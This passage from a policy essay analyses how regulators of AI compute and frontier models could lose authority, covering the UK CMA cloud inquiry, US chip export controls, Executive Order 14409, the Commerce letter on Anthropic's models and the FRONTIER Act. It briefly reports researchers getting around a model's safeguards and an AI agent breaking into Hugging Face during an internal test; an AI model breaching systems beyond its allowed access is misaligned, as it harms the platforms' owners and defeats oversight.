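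Governments also treat compute as strategic. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and British MPs from several parties worry about depending on a few foreign providers. The CMA considers this dependence a matter for ministers. A regulator created to protect cloud customers would need different powers from one created to protect national security.

### Two possible regulators

The first design treats cloud providers like utilities. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying the law of networks and utilities to the concentrated parts of the AI industry. A regulator could control providers' prices, require them to offer all customers fair access, or separate their cloud services from businesses that compete with cloud customers. Without such rules, a provider that also sells AI models could charge a rival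 developer more for the same chips. The CMA found that Microsoft does something similar with software, charging AWS and Google much more for some products than it charges customers of its own cloud.

The second design uses cloud providers to find out who is training powerful models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute, as banks do with their customers, and report those who raise concern. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that providers could keep records, verify what customers report and refuse service to those who break the rules.

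A provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data:

C = N × r × t

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, r the useful operations each chip performs per second, and t the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The estimate does not show what the customer used the compute for.

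### The British cloud inquiry

The CMA began its cloud inquiry in October 2023. In January 2025, while the inquiry was under way, Doug Gurr replaced Marcus Bokkerink as the CMA's chair, at first on an interim basis. Ministers had ousted Bokkerink while pressing the CMA to put more weight on economic growth (Menon, 2026, *Doug Gurr to be named chair of UK's CMA*). Gurr had run Amazon's British business as recently as November 2020 and had also been president of Amazon China (Data Center Dynamics, *Former Amazon boss joins CMA board in midst of cloud market investigation*).

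In July 2025, the independent group that ran the inquiry within the CMA recommended that the CMA give priority to investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. This status would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. The group's chair, Kip Meek, left in January 2026, a year before his term was due to end. He cited fears about the CMA's independence and the lack of progress since his group reported, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside Ex-Amazon Exec's Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog*.

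In February 2026 a committee of MPs raised Gurr's possible conflicts of interest and the CMA's caution in using its new powers, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*. Three days after his hearing, the CMA (2026) announced that he would be permanent chair for five years.

In March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to open the two cloud investigations for now and accepted voluntary changes from both companies instead. They agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer switches, lower those fees for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. But the board opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software because it had seen no material progress on software licensing. Gurr recused himself, and another director chaired the discussion.

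There is a reasonable case for this decision. Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, praised it as pragmatic. The CMA can begin to impose rules only after a nine-month formal investigation, whereas by October both companies had connected their data centres to Google's and dropped fees for customers who leave. The companies also agreed to write the new fee terms into British customers' contracts, so customers can enforce them in court.

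The case against relying on voluntary promises is that the companies decide how much further to go. Radsch (2026), of a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, criticised the CMA in *How the UK Retreated on Cloud* for settling for voluntary promises after its own inquiry had found serious problems. In October 2026 the CMA said customers still faced barriers. It asked for easier ways to manage logins across clouds, planned another review for spring 2027 and did not rule out a full investigation (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on these barriers (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*).

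Amazon gained from the decision, but there is no public evidence that it sought Bokkerink's removal or influenced the board, so the case falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The evidence of political influence is stronger. Ministers removed one chair and chose the next, and the board listed the government's instruction to support growth among the factors it considered. But the board also cited speed and limited resources, so it might have made the same choice under Bokkerink. The CMA lost no legal powers. It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

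The European Commission opened its own investigations in November 2025. It is considering whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither cloud service met the Act's usual thresholds for size and number of users. Designation would bring binding obligations. The Commission is separately examining whether the Act suits cloud services. In April 2026 the gatekeeper cases were still open, and Kirkwood expected them to finish before the CMA's investigation of Microsoft's software.

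Another EU law, the Data Act, bans switching fees from 2027, and several of the British commitments simply extend its requirements to Britain. Kirkwood notes that the CMA often says it aims to match the Digital Markets Act but not go further. If so, an EU decision not to designate the two companies would probably also weaken the case for binding rules in Britain.

### American controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. It regulates compute only partially, since it has no general power over cloud services within the United States. It is also not independent, because its head reports to the commerce secretary, who serves the president. Its recent history therefore shows how easily a government can change compute rules when no law prevents it.

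| Date | Change | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's administration publishes the "diffusion rule", which requires licences for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's administration says it will not enforce the rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | It agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad | Tighter |

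The diffusion rule exempted close allies and capped exports to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. It dropped the rule without a replacement, which left a gap. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

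*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The lobbying is well documented, but whether the sales serve the public interest is disputed. Supporters argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang also had a close relationship with Trump, and a company does not need to capture BIS if it can persuade the president.

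### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and served Chinese customers. American officials suspected that some of its chips had gone on to China illegally, which Megaspeed denies.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put it on its own "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

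The more serious claims come from The New York Times. It reported that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce investigators to ask for a meeting and said that Jeff Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed him to contact them. The investigators refused, and some feared that the contact could compromise their work. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its investigation and hand over the case, a request that officials considered unusual. Commerce could have restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology without waiting for a criminal trial.

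NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that this sequence does not show that Nvidia's email caused the transfer or won the company favourable treatment. Kessler reportedly told the investigators to follow the rules, and there is no evidence that he asked them to share information or change their findings. Prosecutors may also have wanted Commerce to stop so that it would not interfere with the criminal case. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Nvidia said it contacts officials to provide information and seek guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*.

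Commerce's delay in restricting Megaspeed is better established than the reason for it. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four agencies had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, but the decision belonged to Commerce. The joint statement did not explain why Commerce had not acted. Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia's own ban. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but this remains an allegation.

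### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

On 16 November 2026, during the scandal over Megaspeed, BIS released a rule to close the rental gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than those who train frontier models.

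Suppliers must also obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and treat missing information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These requirements come close to Egan and Heim's proposal, but they apply only to certain foreign customers.

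BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. If so, other parts of the executive overrode the responsible department to make the controls stricter. A year earlier, political control had loosened the same controls.

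The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. It now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered renting out computing power. Under *Loper Bright*, judges can reject that view, but the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from much ordinary court review, so a challenge would be hard to bring.

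Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips. A president could not withdraw such a ban without Congress, whereas Trump's administration withdrew the diffusion rule on its own.

### Which design is more exposed?

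The comparison that follows is inference from these cases and from the earlier history of regulators, since neither design exists in full.

A security regulator would be more exposed to corrosive capture than a utility-style regulator, because the people it protects are less likely to defend it. A utility-style regulator helps smaller providers and large customers, who have the money and motive to support it. For example, the Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, publicly urged the CMA to investigate Microsoft without delay. Such allies make it harder for the largest providers to weaken the regulator quietly, although they may also try to use it to hold back a competitor. A security regulator protects the general public, and few voters follow compute thresholds. Providers and customers may also both prefer lax identity checks, which preserve the provider's sale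 and the customer's privacy.

The CMA and a security regulator would both depend on figures from the companies they oversee. The CMA will judge the voluntary changes partly from what AWS and Microsoft report about their use, but it can also ask customers and rivals, who have good reason to complain if switching is still hard. A security regulator has no comparable source. Suppose a customer divides a training run among four providers and rents 700 H100s from each. Each provider sees a customer below a limit of 750 chips, but the customer is using 2,800 in total. BIS's rule counts linked data centres together, but someone has to discover the link. A regulator that received only a summary from each provider would miss the link even if all four were honest, so it would need the underlying records and engineers who can analyse them.

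The government might not back a cloud regulator in a dispute with providers because it is also their customer. Microsoft and AWS appear to be the largest cloud providers to Britain's public sector, and Microsoft has a five-year agreement that gives public bodies discounts on its software and cloud services. The government should welcome a utility-style regulator, since a 5% price cut would save £50 million on every £1 billion it spends. But a minister may value this year's discount more than stronger competition later, and a department that cannot quickly move its records has reason to avoid a dispute with its provider. The problem is worse for a security regulator. Its strongest sanction would be to suspend a provider that repeatedly ignored the rules, but the government would be unlikely to allow this if hospitals and the armed forces relied on that provider.

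A regulator could lose authority if the activity it regulates moves abroad. A utility-style regulator has power over providers that want to sell to local customers. AWS cannot escape British access rules without giving up British business, though it can threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere, which may worry a government that wants growth. Training runs are easier to move because they do not have to take place near a model's users. If Britain alone required identity checks, a developer could rent its chips in another country, as Chinese companies did in Southeast Asia. The United States can partly prevent this because its export law applies to American chips abroad. Few other countries have that power, so their security regulators would need agreements with each other.

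The two designs also differ in their exposure to the other routes.

| Route | More exposed design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the industry | Both | A few large firms employ many of the people with the necessary skills |
| Budget cuts | Security | The number of chips and customers grows quickly, and successful prevention is hard to see |
| A duty to promote growth | Utility-style | Ministers can argue that access and price rules discourage new data centres |
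| Outdated legal definitions | Security | A threshold based on chips or operations loses its meaning as technology improves |
| Direction by politicians | Security | Governments treat chip controls as foreign policy and may bargain with them |

Some weakness in a utility-style regulator might be justified, particularly over prices. The power plant in the commitment problem lasts twenty years, so a government can hold down its income for a long time before the town runs short of electricity. Suppose AI chips cost 100 and last only five years, so their owner needs 20 a year on top of running costs. If a government cut this to 5, it would get cheap compute for a few years at most, and then nobody would want to buy the next generation of chips. Because the government would suffer much sooner for breaking its promise, it has less need of an independent price regulator to reassure investors. Price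 controls could also do more harm in a market where three large firms are still investing. If the regulator gave up its power over prices but kept strict rules on access and switching, that alone would not be good evidence of capture.

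## How would a regulator of access to frontier models lose authority?

A government can regulate the chips used to train a frontier model, or it can regulate the finished model. Regulating the finished model involves three separate powers:

- **Release:** deciding whether a developer may release a model at all.
- **Users:** deciding who may use it.
- **Fair access:** making the developer serve customers, including competitors, on equal terms.

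Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. To protect the public from it, a regulator can use the first power to hold the model back until the developer has tested it, and the second to let banks and hospitals repair their systems with it before anyone else gets it. The third power protects customers from the developer. The regulator can use it to stop the developer from refusing to supply a bank that also buys from a rival.

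Anderljung and colleagues made an influential early proposal for the first power in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread easily. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and empower a supervisor to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. Several of the authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so critics could easily suspect that licensing would protect large developers from competition.

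Congress has not passed a licensing law. In 2026 the US government began to use the first two powers anyway.

### The voluntary review

In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to be "covered". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and could choose to select those partners with the government. The section of the order that sets out this process does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing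 a model.

The industry influenced these terms before the review existed. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The law firm Pillsbury also mentions reports that the White House edited the order in response to industry concerns. Companies wanted a shorter review and got one. Whether that hurt the public depends on how long a useful test takes, and nobody had yet run one under the order.

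### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export control powers. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off the models for everyone.

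On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

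The letter had a weak legal basis. It cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation meant to keep items away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown raises three difficulties:

1. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or source code, as a controlled technology.
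2. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
3. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The end of the controls may leave the court with little to decide. The government could then use its argument for the controls against another developer without knowing whether they are lawful.

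Commerce reportedly acted after a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. If the company was a competitor, it stood to gain when the models went offline. The warning could still be true, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern. But a company can easily use a regulator against a rival by sending it a tip, particularly if officials can act within days and the rival cannot see or answer the accusation first. A regulator needs tips from competitors, because they are among the few outsiders who understand the technology, but it also needs enough expertise to check them.

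### Is this licensing?

OpenAI had planned a general launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its framework for future reviews in early August but did not publish it.

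*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, helps choose the first users and tells companies when they may release a model. A developer that has seen Anthropic lose two products overnight will treat a government request as mandatory.

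There are good arguments against the label. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and OpenAI agreed to the delay. The June letter applied to one company for less than three weeks, and the reported reason was a flaw in the company's safeguards rather than a refusal to join the review. A government might also have acted quickly on such a flaw under an ordinary safety law. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

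The June letter created a licence requirement, at least for foreign users, but the review is better described as a request backed by a threat. The clearest test would be whether the government acted against a developer that released a covered model without offering it for review. If it did nothing, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

A power based on threats is easy to lose because a later president could stop making requests without repealing anything, and no company or member of the public could sue for a review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. But the framework could just as easily disappear before Congress builds on it.

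### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create a legal system of oversight for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would divide their developers into three groups, and each group would also have the duties of the groups above it in the table.

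| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) |

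An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety framework and other precautions are good enough, whereas the yearly audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot have the report softened before officials see it. The developer then has fourteen days to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.

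Under the bill, developers would not need approval before releasing a model. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe mainly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. An order could apply to particular users or uses, so the bill covers the first two powers in an emergency, but it does nothing to guarantee fair access.

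A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules, license the IVOs and review incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary about an emergency order but could ignore the advice. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so the bill risks repeating the conflict between promoting and regulating an industry that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

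An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget and no special power to hire experts, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. An earlier draft, published in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical staff. The new office would have 180 days to write most of its rules, while still looking for the people to write them. Unless Congress fixes this before passing the bill, the regulator would start out as short of money and staff as other regulators were after years of cuts.

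Trahan was revising the bill by November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. By 26 November, Trahan had published a summary but no new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

That article also describes a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might have missed the breach that prompted it. In that breach, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test that involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers developers' internal use of models, so it would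 be harder to evade in this way.

### The National AI Charter Act

The proposed National AI Charter Act resembles older laws for banks and utilities. It would create an authority funded by fees, require charters that come up for renewal every ten years, and separate AI infrastructure from AI models.

Separating chip rental from model sales deals with part of the fair access problem. A company that does both has a reason to give rival developers worse terms, and separation removes that reason. Separation is also easier to enforce than a rule on fair terms, because officials can see who owns a data centre more easily than they can judge whether thousands of contracts treat customers equally. It would not stop a model developer from refusing to serve a particular bank, so the regulator would still need an access rule for that.

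Companies that own both chips and models would fight the separation hard, before and after it became law. But once they had split, reversing the split would be expensive, and the newly independent infrastructure companies would not want to become part of a competitor. Patashnik found the same kind of protection against reversal in airline deregulation.

If fees funded the authority, it wouldn't need taxpayers' money, but Congress might still limit its spending, as it did with the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fee income would also be vulnerable because few companies would pay it. If five developers split a $200 million budget equally and one stops building frontier models, the authority loses $40 million unless it can charge the other four more.

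### Too few evaluators

All three arrangements depend on people who can test a frontier model, many of whom work for the developers. Testing is also getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that understanding why models act as they do is becoming more difficult.

The FRONTIER Act is unusually vulnerable to this shortage. Its assessment duty does not begin until a year after the under secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work. If nobody qualifies, or if the office has too few staff to process applications, the duty never begins. A commerce secretary who disliked the law could get the same result by appointing an under secretary who rejected every applicant as unqualified. In either case, developers could legally go without assessments even though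 Congress had not repealed the law.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, expects competition between them to improve their methods faster than a law could. But developers choose which IVO to hire, so competition may also make IVOs more lenient, as can happen when banks choose their regulator. Rules on who pays the IVOs could reduce this problem, but the bill mostly leaves those rules to the under secretary.

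The bill's main defence is that an IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected. The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's failure to act was to blame, so it has a reason to report bad news. But disasters are too rare to expose most lenient IVOs, just as a few years without an accident cannot show that reactors are safe. The under secretary would have to find poor work before it caused harm, which requires the same scarce experts. If only two IVOs existed, closing one would leave the other to assess every very large developer.

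A charter authority would probably employ its own evaluators and could pay them from its fees. This would stop developers from choosing their own assessors, but the authority would have to compete with developers for staff, who might later want to return to those companies.

### Access on the developer's terms

An evaluator can only judge what the developer shows it. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer decides whether to offer a model, and the 30 days are a maximum rather than a guaranteed period. If officials asked for more time or for internal records, the developer could decline, although it might worry about another letter from the Commerce Department.

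The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Developers may impose only narrow security measures to protect trade secrets, and the IVO must describe any serious limits on its access in its report. The yearly auditors have weaker access, because a developer may restrict their note-taking and forbid them to copy documents. An auditor who has to work from memory will find it hard to prove that a document contradicts what the company said.

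The larger gap is that the bill does not list rejecting the IVO's advice as an offence. It fines a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report. But a developer could respond to every report on time and change nothing, unless the under secretary's rules made the correction compulsory or the danger became imminent enough for an emergency order.

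The standard also leaves room for argument. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $60 billion of benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, would pass because the expected harm is $20 billion. At a 4% chance, the expected harm is $80 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 4%, and the developer, who knows most about the benefits, has a strong incentive to estimate them generously. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lawyers refused to read a similar balancing test into the agency's safety mandate.

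A charter authority could make full access a condition of the charter. It would still need smaller penalties to enforce that condition, because a threat to close a leading AI company over a missing document would not be believable.

### Secret criteria

Under the executive order, the test for deciding which models are covered is classified. This is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking abilities could help attackers and let developers train their models to score well on it. But secrecy also hides any weakening of the test. If the NSA raised the score at which a model counts as covered from 60 to 80, fewer models would face review and outsiders would not see the change.

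The framework for the reviews was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered or even who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent, but the lack of a public text is easy to verify. A government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the time limits and the grounds for refusing a release.

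The FRONTIER Act would require much of this. The under secretary would have to propose rules publicly and take comments, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of the IVOs' reports. The secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, also with redactions, and send Congress every order within three days.

One of its public criteria could still weaken over time. The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a quarter of that two years later. It would then fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous. The drafters may have wanted to stop officials from extending the law to small companies, but if the regulator shrinks its own jurisdiction, only Congress can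 restore it.

### Rules that only large firms can meet

Licensing can also shut out competitors, as Stigler expected. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it raises costs by 0.2% for a developer that spends $10 billion a year and by 20% for one that spends $100 million. The present practice favours companies with good contacts in Washington and developers that keep control of their models. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot limit access to trusted partners for the first month, because anyone can copy the weights.

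Large firms have often opposed such rules, which is a serious objection to this theory. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill that applied to the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. In 2026, the industry officials in BGR's account wanted a federal review shorter than 90 days. If they had seen the review mainly as a barrier to competitors, they might have welcomed the longer one.

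A company can resist a rule and later find it useful, as Viscusi thought textile firms did with the cotton dust standard, so opposition does not settle the question. Companies also disagree with each other and change their positions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in November 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers a developer only if it has very large models and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. It would therefore not burden small competitors. But Commerce would be the only agency allowed to try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk. After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved,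 and so might any company worried about arbitrary treatment. Requiring a judge's approval would also slow efforts to stop a model that really was dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act likewise puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. This evidence suggests that, for these two bills at least, weak rules are a greater risk than rules that block entry. A charter requirement that applied to every developer could be more restrictive, because the authority could use it to exclude newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. Exempting small developers would reduce that danger, and separating infrastructure from models would help new developers rent chips on fair terms.

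### Favour and punishment by the executive

The present practice gives the executive the most freedom to reward or punish. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Such an administration could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, but the actual administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether the June letter reflected danger or hostility.

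The FRONTIER Act would limit such treatment. The secretary would have to give written reasons, and a developer could get a hearing within weeks and challenge a final order in court. But a provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A company could lose most of its lead over a competitor in that time.

The bill also says that no official, including the president, may restrict a model in any other way because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce based the June letter partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and it could avoid the clause by giving only that reason in a future letter. The clause makes improper restrictions unenforceable, but this is little help against a request like the one to OpenAI, since a company that complies voluntarily has no order to challenge. The under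 secretary could also revoke an IVO's licence on the ground that technology had made its methods obsolete, which would be a convenient excuse for removing an assessor who had criticised a favoured company.

Ten-year charters would shield companies from a president's changing preferences between renewals, since each would run through two or three presidential elections. But companies would have a strong incentive to please whoever controlled renewal, because so much would depend on it. Congress refused to renew the First Bank of the United States' twenty-year charter in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's in 1832, making it an issue in that year's election. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the head of a charter authority, so formal independence would offer little protection when a charter came up for renewal.

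State governments are the best remaining check, because the president cannot dismiss their officials. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers, even if the federal government does nothing. But as introduced, it also bars states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, so no state could impose these duties if the federal office failed. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum by overriding only weaker state laws.

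With that change, the bill may lose its Republican support. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill he disliked. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in frontier safety rules among members of both parties. A law that one party passed alone would be more vulnerable to coalitional drift after the next change of government, and a regulator without a budget, staff or experienced IVOs would have few allies to defend it.

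## Have the existing AI oversight bodies already been weakened?

Britain, the United States and the EU have public bodies that examine frontier models. The British and American ones are testing centres inside government departments. They are not independent regulators and have never had the power to stop a release, so they had little formal authority to lose. The EU's AI Office is also part of the executive, but its powers have grown.

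| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | November 2023 | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Powers | Voluntary testing, then and now | Voluntary testing, then and now | Few at first; enforcement against model developers since August 2026 |
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce it grew from; now about $80 million a year | $10 million a year, unchanged since 2024 | A share of the European Commission's budget |
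| Staff | About 30 researchers in spring 2024; over 100 technical staff by 2025 | Small; three heads since April 2026 | 140 planned in 2024; over 125 in 2025 |
| Stated mission | Was AI safety, now security | Was AI safety, now standards, security and American leadership | Enforce the AI Act and promote European AI, from the start |

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in 2023, and leading developers agreed to let it test their models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, so the change mattered little to people mainly worried about catastrophes and more to those worried about bias, such as software that unfairly rejects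 loan applications.

The institute's greater weakness is that it never received legal powers. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a new law would make the companies' testing commitments binding and put the institute at arm's length from government. The institute still has no statutory basis. A minister can change what it studies or close it without a vote in Parliament, and a developer can refuse to give it access to a model without breaking any law.

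Ministers exercised ordinary political control when they changed the institute's name and remit, since it was part of their own department. The missing law is harder to explain. Developers gain from the delay, but the government also had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with them. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That agreement shows a shared interest, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or any other company asked ministers to hold back the law.

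### The American centre

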